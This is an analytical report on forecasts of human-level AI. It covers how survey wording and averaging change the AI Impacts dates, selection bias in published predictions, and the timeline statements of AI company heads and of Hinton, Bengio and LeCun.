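Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. As noted in the first section, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead).

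The same difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-years form, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. For FAOL, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form expected a 50% chance after 70 years, while the median respondent in the fixed-years form gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

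One possible reason is that each form of the question suggests an answer. Asking for a 50% date implies that there is one, and most people will look for it within a period they can imagine. Someone asked for a probability for the next ten years can write zero, as at least half the FAOL respondents did. The headline results combine answers to both forms.

Changing the form of the answer therefore doubles the predicted wait for HLMI, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" almost quadruples it. By comparison, the predicted date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period in which researchers developed the first large language models.

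### From three answers to one date

The team calculated the headline date of 2047, which no respondent gave. As described in the first section, the team fits a curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%. Both the fitting and the averaging affect the result.

Suppose a respondent has given probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. The team uses a gamma distribution, whose cumulative probability *F* depends on a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and chooses the two numbers that bring the curve closest to the three points:

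$$\min_{k,\,\theta}\;\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points exactly. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put the chance of the event within 150 years at 90%, where the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. Such cases are a minority, however, and the overall result barely changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points.

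The averaging has a larger effect than one might expect. Take two forecasters who each think the event is equally likely to happen in every year that it hasn't happened yet. One has a median of 10 years and the other of 100. Their averaged curve is

$$\bar F(t)=\tfrac12\bigl(1-2^{-t/10}\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-2^{-t/100}\bigr)$$

It reaches 50% when

$$2^{-t/10}+2^{-t/100}=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t\approx 26 \text{ years}$$

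The average of the two forecasters' probabilities reaches 50% at 26 years, when the early forecaster is at 83.5% and the late one at 16.5%. The midpoint of their medians is 55 years, more than twice as long.

The combined date also responds much more to the early forecaster. Raising the late forecaster's median from 100 years to 1,000 moves the combined date from 26 years to 49, while raising the early forecaster's from 10 years to 20 moves it from 26 to 41. The ten-year change therefore has about two-thirds of the effect of the 900-year change. The late forecaster's curve cannot go below zero, so once it is near zero, it makes little difference whether she expects the event in the year 3000 or never.

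The method is still valid for someone who trusts all the respondents equally. For someone who thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, 26 years is the correct median, but neither forecaster holds that opinion.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities form, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two forecasters say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. This method fails on this survey because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such answer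 determines the result.

Adamczewski takes the median respondent's probability for each year and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he thinks they are about the same event. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the headline date of 2047, although he used the same answers, which shows how much the date depends on choices that few readers of the headline know about. He has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 is not a correction of 2047.

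### How widely the respondents disagree

The respondents all publish in the same few places and answered within the same three weeks, but their forecasts differ widely. In the fixed-probabilities form, 15% put the 50% date for HLMI at 7 years or less (2030 or earlier), and another 15% put it at 50 years or more (2073 or later). Answers in the fixed-years form were even further apart. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, 15% said 10% or less and another 15% said 95% or more.

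Respondents disagree even more about FAOL. The same middle range for its 50% date runs from 20 years to 200. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves give to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The average is close to 50% around then mainly because it combines these two groups, and few respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2100 near 50%.

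The chart that Grace and colleagues published has a narrow band around the averaged curve, which can give a false impression of agreement. They explain that the band measures how precisely they know the average opinion, and that it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' opinions had moved closer together.

The range is so wide that Russell's eighty years would not have been an extreme answer. Among responses to the fixed-probabilities form, it would have been close to the middle for FAOL and in the latest 15% for HLMI.

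### From 2060 to 2042

The team has asked nearly the same questions in each round, so the changes over time are more informative than any single date.

| Survey conducted | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

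The first three rows are from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents for the latest round, and the dates come from Portfolio.

The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from researchers forecasting an earlier date. Almost all of that revision came after the summer of 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and the 2023 respondents had also seen two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI.

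The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 does not seem to come from a change in who answered. The team expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues held views similar to those of the others. In the fixed-probabilities form, where the team tested the difference between the two years, it was far too large to be due to chance.

The jump is suspicious because forecasts for specific tasks changed so little at the same time. The team asked about 32 identical tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Researchers moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year, compared with 48 years for FAOL. Near-term dates have less room to move, and slightly faster progress each year adds up over decades. Even so, researchers who had learned something important about how soon machines would do everything might be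 expected to change their forecasts for individual tasks more. It seems likely that researchers hold the distant dates loosely, and that a general impression of fast progress can shift those dates by decades.

AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so its forecast of 2042 was 21 months old when it appeared. No respondent had seen the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026. The sample consisted of people who had published in 2023, so it left out everyone who entered the field later.

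In the 14 months between the last two rounds, the HLMI date moved five years earlier. If researchers had kept revising at that pace until October 2026, they would now say about 2034. That extrapolates from two points, and researchers could just as well have revised more slowly or in the other direction. The survey shows what AI researchers thought at the end of 2024, and a newspaper that reports it as their current opinion is probably giving too late a date.

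A more recent poll gives much shorter timelines, but it is not comparable. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. It found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This definition requires far less than every task, sets no condition on cost and leaves out physical work, so a person could sensibly tell Cybernews that AGI is already here and still answer "2042" to AI Impacts.

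In the poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought that it already exists or will within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. Russell inferred in 2019 that missing breakthroughs meant a long wait, but some researchers now evidently expect them to come quickly.

### Who answers

The response rate has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In the latest round, Portfolio reports, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* argues that such rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Even at a normal response rate, the results could be biased if the people who answer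 have different timelines from those who don't.

To reduce bias, the team writes to every author it can reach instead of choosing experts, and it pays respondents. It also describes the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk are not especially attracted or put off. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% continued to the end. That rules out a large bias from people who gave up halfway, but not from the 85% who never started.

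The team compared demographic details and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Those who did respond expected HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies probably also makes the survey's date too late, if they share their employers' short timelines. But Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the date too early.

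People who work on AI safety probably respond to these surveys more often than others, as AI Impacts concedes. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer. A group of that size could shift the average forecast a little, but not by decades, as changing the question's wording does.

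### Forecasts of narrower tasks

Forecasts for individual tasks can be checked sooner than forecasts of HLMI, but it is often hard to decide whether a task has been done. One task in the surveys is to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2017, a program called Libratus beat professional players, but it played one opponent at a time, whereas a tournament has full tables. The task was still on the list in 2023, and respondents still gave it a future date.

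Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks in the survey whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Their curves start at the date of the survey, so even a task that AI had mastered years before gets a 50% date slightly in the future. For tasks such as transcribing speech or writing simple Python code, a date shortly after the survey may mean only that many respondents thought AI had already done them.

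Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later surveys moved 15 to a later date and only three to an earlier one, even as the date for HLMI moved earlier. The 2019 survey was an exception. Its respondents expected many milestones sooner than those in 2016 had, so opinion on specific tasks seems to have gone back and forth.

In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected some by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. They expected proving publishable mathematical theorems to take much longer. Grace and colleagues plotted that milestone, along with surgery and full automation of labor, on a separate chart for the most distant milestones, marked in half-centuries. If Russell's account of an OpenAI system that solved hundreds of important mathematical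 problems in 2026 is even roughly right, the forecast for mathematics was much too late.

Forecasts tied to a measured score leave less room for argument. In spring 2026, for example, the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. In April, the best system could do so only for tasks that take an hour and a half.

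## Predictions made in public, from early AI to today's company heads

People who predict AI in essays or interviews choose to speak, under their own names and often with something to gain, while survey respondents answer anonymously and only when asked. Public forecasts could mislead because the people who make them are unusual, or because they say something different in public from the probability they would give after careful thought. Collections of old predictions give some evidence about who makes public forecasts, but evidence about what those people privately think is much harder to find.

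### Ninety-five published predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes the 95 that gave a date for machines with human-level abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the year to which the predictor gave a 50% probability, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He left dates for only partial AI or for superintelligence unadjusted, because the list had about as many of each. Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, so he judged from context. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the collection, notes that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably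 mean nearly the same thing, but the method can put them 50 years apart. Russell's eighty years could have entered such a database as 2099 or as 2059.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old suspicion that predictors always put AI 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. Of the 95 predictions, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a lot for a ten-year window, but nearly two-thirds fell outside it, and predictors' dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern among experts weak evidence.

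They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-serious claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (*r* = −0.017). This also counts against the weaker idea that people predict AI within their lifetimes because they want to see it, since older predictors would then give shorter waits.

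The paper's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used records how a person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the entries. An expert who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by field.

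| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are tiny. The percentages for the 10-to-25-year range fit counts of 7 out of 13, 6 out of 22, 7 out of 15 and 1 out of 8, so a few different predictions would change the table. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

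Part of the paper's case against forecasters concerned 15 predictions that had already failed. These showed about the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictors were repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction have failed. The failures include more short predictions than long ones, even though opinion never changed. If the whole collection has the same spread as the failures, later predictors must have given fewer distant dates than earlier ones, so the match doesn't show that they think alike.

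AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. But the six from before 1980 all had waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

### Who got into the collection

Muehlhauser (2016) looked at where these predictions came from, in a review of past AI forecasts separate from his work on definitions. He used the cleaned collection of 65 and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts a further 29 as "other", but that would make 75 predictions. The 70% is correct if the remainder is 19.)

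MIRI paid for the original search and created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. The search may therefore have collected the predictions this community could find most easily, and Muehlhauser suspects that people in machine learning would have collected a different set. The cluster at 15 to 25 years may partly reflect the views of a few hundred acquaintances.

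Muehlhauser also read the famous early forecasts in context, and some are less embarrassing than their reputation suggests. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also contained factual errors, including misspelling the name of the robot it was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

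The mathematician I. J. Good is harder to excuse, since he published his own numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted wait grew from 16 years to 24.

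After about 1973, published predictions almost stopped. The collection has only three between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The AI boom of the early 1980s produced many confident claims about programs for narrow jobs, but hardly anyone predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Someone who counts only published dates could interpret this gap as pessimism.

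### Public statements and survey answers

AI Impacts has the best available measure of how public forecasts differ. It compared statements in the collection with surveys of similar people, and in four cases the comparison gives an exact difference.

| Survey respondents | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2051 | 2062 | +11 years |
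| AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| Attendees of a 2009 AGI conference | 2033 | 2040 | +7 years |
| People mostly outside AI (Bainbridge's survey) | 2062 | 2085 | +23 years |

The average of these differences is almost ten years. Three other surveys had mixed groups of respondents, and their medians fell within the range of comparable statements. AI Impacts variously describes the gap as about a decade, zero to two decades and, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, less than a decade. It calls the comparison rough. Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and public statements, so some people are compared partly with themselves.

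The true gap between public statements and surveys could also be larger. If an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060 and somebody says yes, the collection lists 2060 as their prediction, even if they expect AI in 2030. This error makes public statements look later than the speakers' real opinions. Surveys avoid it because they usually ask for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

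Several kinds of selection could produce a gap even if everyone is honest. Somebody who expects AI in ten years has a reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while somebody who expects it in a century will probably write about something else. Negative forecasts are also easily left out of the record. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an early version of the collection included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's that none would.

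Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of this selection, because AGI researchers may also know something that others don't.

The differences described so far are between groups. We can only tell whether a particular speaker says one thing and believes another by following that person over time. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have made enough public forecasts for us to do this.

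### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seems like a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away, unless companies or governments slowed down for safety reasons. He said this estimate did not cover AI that could take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

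His better-known forecast is about a much more capable system, which he called "powerful AI" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

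Later statements of Amodei's 2024 forecast have often left out its caveat that powerful AI could take longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a policy submission that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, restored the caveat, writing that powerful AI could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out". Semafor reported that it "could be two years away", but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, wrote in *Fortune* that it "will arrive within the next two years". A few weeks later, Amodei recalled his 2024 essay as saying "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he added that this was a hunch and could be off by a year or two.

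He gave that account in another interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, which also contains his most complete probabilities. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He split the remaining 10% roughly equally between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the possibility that AI would not master work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. Later in the conversation he said 95% or 99% for the same ten years. He also had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

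Amodei's short-range hunch and his ten-year confidence could come from one coherent view. If the yearly chance is constant, as in the table of Russell's possible medians, a median wait of three years gives a 90% chance within ten years, and a median of two years gives 97%. But on that view, the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026 was only about 18% to 26% when he spoke, and the chance by the end of 2027 was about 35% to 48%. A reader of Anthropic's White House submission would have expected much higher chances.

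In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, by which models improve steadily with more computing power and data, held for another year or two.

### Sam Altman

Altman, who heads OpenAI, has often given timeframes for advanced AI but rarely probabilities. In May 2023, he and two colleagues wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

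If these forecasts all describe roughly the same thing, his date moved from about 2033 to about 2028 in less than three years. But a corporation's worth of work and "early versions" of superintelligence may be different events, and "conceivable", "possible" and "might" could each mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

The date most widely attributed to Altman, 2025, is probably one he never gave. In November 2024, an interviewer asked what he was looking forward to in 2025, and he answered "AGI", then mentioned that he was going to have a child. News reports turned this into a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025. In January 2025, he wrote on social media that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He had already written in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, but he gave no date for that. Reading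 both statements could understandably leave someone confused.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has often said that they thought of AGI as a twenty-year project, which points to 2030, although a plan for a research company is not exactly a forecast. In May 2023, he said that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In 2025, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and repeated this at Davos in January 2026. His definition of AGI is strict, requiring all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the creativity to come up with a theory like general relativity.

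News coverage also tends to drop the hedges in his answers. In March 2025, he said that over the next five to ten years many of the abilities AI lacks would emerge and "we'll start moving towards" AGI. CNBC reported in its headline that human-level AI would be here in five to ten years.

Legg has the longest record of the four. In 2009 he wrote on his blog that for the previous ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in about 2025. At the end of 2011 he published a log-normal probability distribution that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. In October 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. By December 2025 he was calling that milestone "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and expected fuller AGI some years later. Hassabis sets a higher bar than the abilities of a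 typical person, which may explain the two-year gap between their medians.

The median of a log-normal curve follows from its mode and its mean, both counted in years from the date of the forecast:

$$\text{median}=\text{mode}^{1/3}\times\text{mean}^{2/3}=14^{1/3}\times 17^{2/3}\approx 16 \text{ years}$$

Counted from 2011, this gives a median of 2027. The same curve has its 10% date in 2021 and its 90% date in 2036. But Kruel also interviewed Legg that year, and Legg gave him 2018, 2028 and 2050 for the three dates. The medians are only one year apart, but the 90% dates are 14 years apart. Even a person who has thought carefully about his forecast and states it as a probability can give quite different answers within six months. With that much variation, it would be hard to detect a speaker who deliberately shifted his public date by five years.

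Legg's record also gives some reason to doubt the old suspicion that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because that distance is comfortable. His 2009 forecast was in that range, at 16 to 19 years away. To keep a comfortable distance, he would have had to move the date later as the years passed, as Good did. He left it unchanged, and in October 2026 his deadline, the end of 2028, is a little over two years away.

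### Forecasts that have come due

Several of these speakers' nearer dates have already passed.

| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" with learned vision, movement and basic language | 2019 | Late. DeepMind's Gato (2022) is a plausible match |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated human for an hour | 2025–2026 | Probably right, but without an agreed test |
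| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | 2025 | Agents arrived, but a material effect on output is hard to show |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, perhaps nearly all within a year | September 2025, March 2026 | Too early for the industry, and doubtful even at Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Right if the mathematical results that Russell cited hold up |

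Gato was a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did most of these rather badly, so a stricter judge could say that Legg's proto-AGI arrived even later. Altman's 2026 forecast is from his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he also suggested that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Amodei's forecast about code is the easiest to check, but whether it came true is still disputed. He made it in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Eleven months later, he told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers. He complained that people had misunderstood him as predicting that companies would need 90% fewer programmers, and he called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026,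 Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May 2026. Perhaps Amodei was counting all the lines written and the later document only those that staff accepted. Still, eight months after the deadline, the published figure apparently did not confirm the 90%, let alone "nearly all", even at Anthropic, where conditions were most favorable.

Patel also asked Amodei in 2023 about his testimony to the US Senate, in which he had warned that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years. Amodei said he wouldn't call this 100% likely and that it could be 50-50. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That fits the warning, but the safeguards were a precaution and don't show whether the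 model would have helped.

Powerful AI itself was not overdue in October 2026. The forecast "as early as 2026" can never be proved wrong, because it allows any later date. Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" is more definite, and it should be clear by the spring of 2027 whether the company was right.

### Company targets

A company can set a target date without believing that it will probably meet it. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said that it might totally fail to meet these goals. Because the goals had no probability attached, reporting that "Altman expects automated AI researchers by March 2028" would misrepresent a goal as a forecast.

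OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its target for an AI research intern on time. It defines an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and made the measurements itself, which is reasonable for managing a research program but makes its success less informative than an outside forecaster's would be. It kept its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. That target is not a predicted date for AGI, because a machine that does AI research may not be able to do most other jobs.

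Anthropic's June document is worded more cautiously. It describes AI that designs its own successor without human help as "not inevitable" but possibly closer than most institutions are ready for, which does not commit the company to a date.

### What the speakers have to gain

A company head who says that AGI is close can more easily justify spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, and can tell recruits that the field's most important years are about to happen at his company. An early date also helps get politicians' attention. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for export controls on chips and a rapid expansion of power supply, both of which sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. Quartz read Amodei's 2026 essay as partly "a positioning statement" by the head of a leading AI company. OpenAI had an unusually direct incentive, because its agreement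 with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. Under the version they signed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts has to confirm any OpenAI declaration that it has built AGI.

Other incentives favor predicting a late date, or none. A forecast of superintelligence in two years can frighten the public, invite regulation, and fail while the person who made it is still in office. AI researchers had learned this by 1984, when Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by warning that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter". Two years earlier, Patrick Winston of MIT had complained that when money was short, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He was describing how the same person could feel pressure from funders to exaggerate and pressure from the field's history to be modest.

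A forecaster with a motive can still be sincere, and an insincere forecast can still be right. Expecting AGI soon may also lead people to found AI companies. Someone who believed in 2010 that AGI would come within twenty years had a much better reason to found DeepMind than someone who expected it in 2100. Legg was already publishing his date before DeepMind existed, so the company's interests cannot explain it.

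Because speakers' motives can affect their predictions, it helps to look at other evidence, such as how they spend their money. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. Amodei answered that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if the growth continued. But if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power on that assumption and revenue came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. A delay in the geniuses' arrival from mid-2027 to mid-2028 would be just as ruinous.

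Amodei said most of his doubt was about how fast customers would pay for powerful AI, which might take anywhere from one year to five. Patel replied that this view seemed compatible with being ten years away from trillions of dollars in value. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how the industry would not have trillions in revenue before 2030. A company that could fail if its forecast is off by one year should be careful even if its leaders think an early date is likely, so the exchange doesn't show that Amodei privately expects a later one. It does suggest that he acts on the hedged version of his forecast, and that the unhedged version in the White House submission overstated what the company was prepared to bet on.

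Private correspondence is better evidence, and a little of it became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that robotics should be completely solved within three years. They thought there would be enough computing power for a real chance of AGI in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, which might take another two to four years to find. That would have meant AGI as early as 2023 to 2025. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it had said publicly only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

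In this case the private forecast was more specific and far more optimistic than the public one, the reverse of what critics of AI hype usually suspect. But the two were made a year and a half apart, and the private one was in an email to Musk, who was then OpenAI's most important donor, so there was still an incentive to impress him.

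## Why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Today's leading AI systems all build on that work. In *Daedalus*, Manyika and LeCun (2026) recall that fifteen years earlier the three were trying to make neural networks respectable again. A lack of expertise therefore can't explain why Hinton now warns that machines may soon surpass us, while LeCun thinks most of the industry is on the wrong track. But the dates they forecast are much closer together than their public statements suggest.

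### Hinton's range

In March 2023, Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less, Futurism reported. In May, after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he predicted on Twitter that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years, "but without much confidence". The Next Web (2023) gave his earlier forecast as 30 to 50 years, and Hinton has since given that range himself.

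Hinton had always believed that the brain was better than any machine, according to *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026), a Chinese essay on his change of mind. He had also thought neural networks only did statistics, until he saw language models explain jokes and reason in several steps. In early 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and merely smaller.

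His main argument for this is about hardware. Bengio summarizes it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Many computers can learn in parallel and share what they have learned almost instantly, while people have to use language, which carries about 39 bits per second in speech. At that rate, a speaker would need about 13,000 years to pass on a trillion of a network's adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each. The argument is a good reason to think that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AI will reach human level.

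Hinton's estimates do not show the steadily shortening timeline that press reports suggest. In 2023 he said 5 to 20 years, or 2028–2043. In April 2025, PPC Land described his new estimate of 4 to 19 years as a significant acceleration, but that range was 2029–2044, a year later than the old one. That August, he said AGI "could be more than twenty years, or just a few years". MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) repeated a Forbes column's claim that this was a sharp tightening, although the new range is wider because it has no upper end.

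Hinton's range got shorter in November 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), he said on the American television program *Firing Line* that AI could be smarter than people in three to ten years, or between 2029 and 2036. The late end of his range is now seven years earlier than in May 2023, and the early end is a year later. The newspaper mentioned only the three years in its headline. The headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report on lectures that Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the same week, also includes "three-year".

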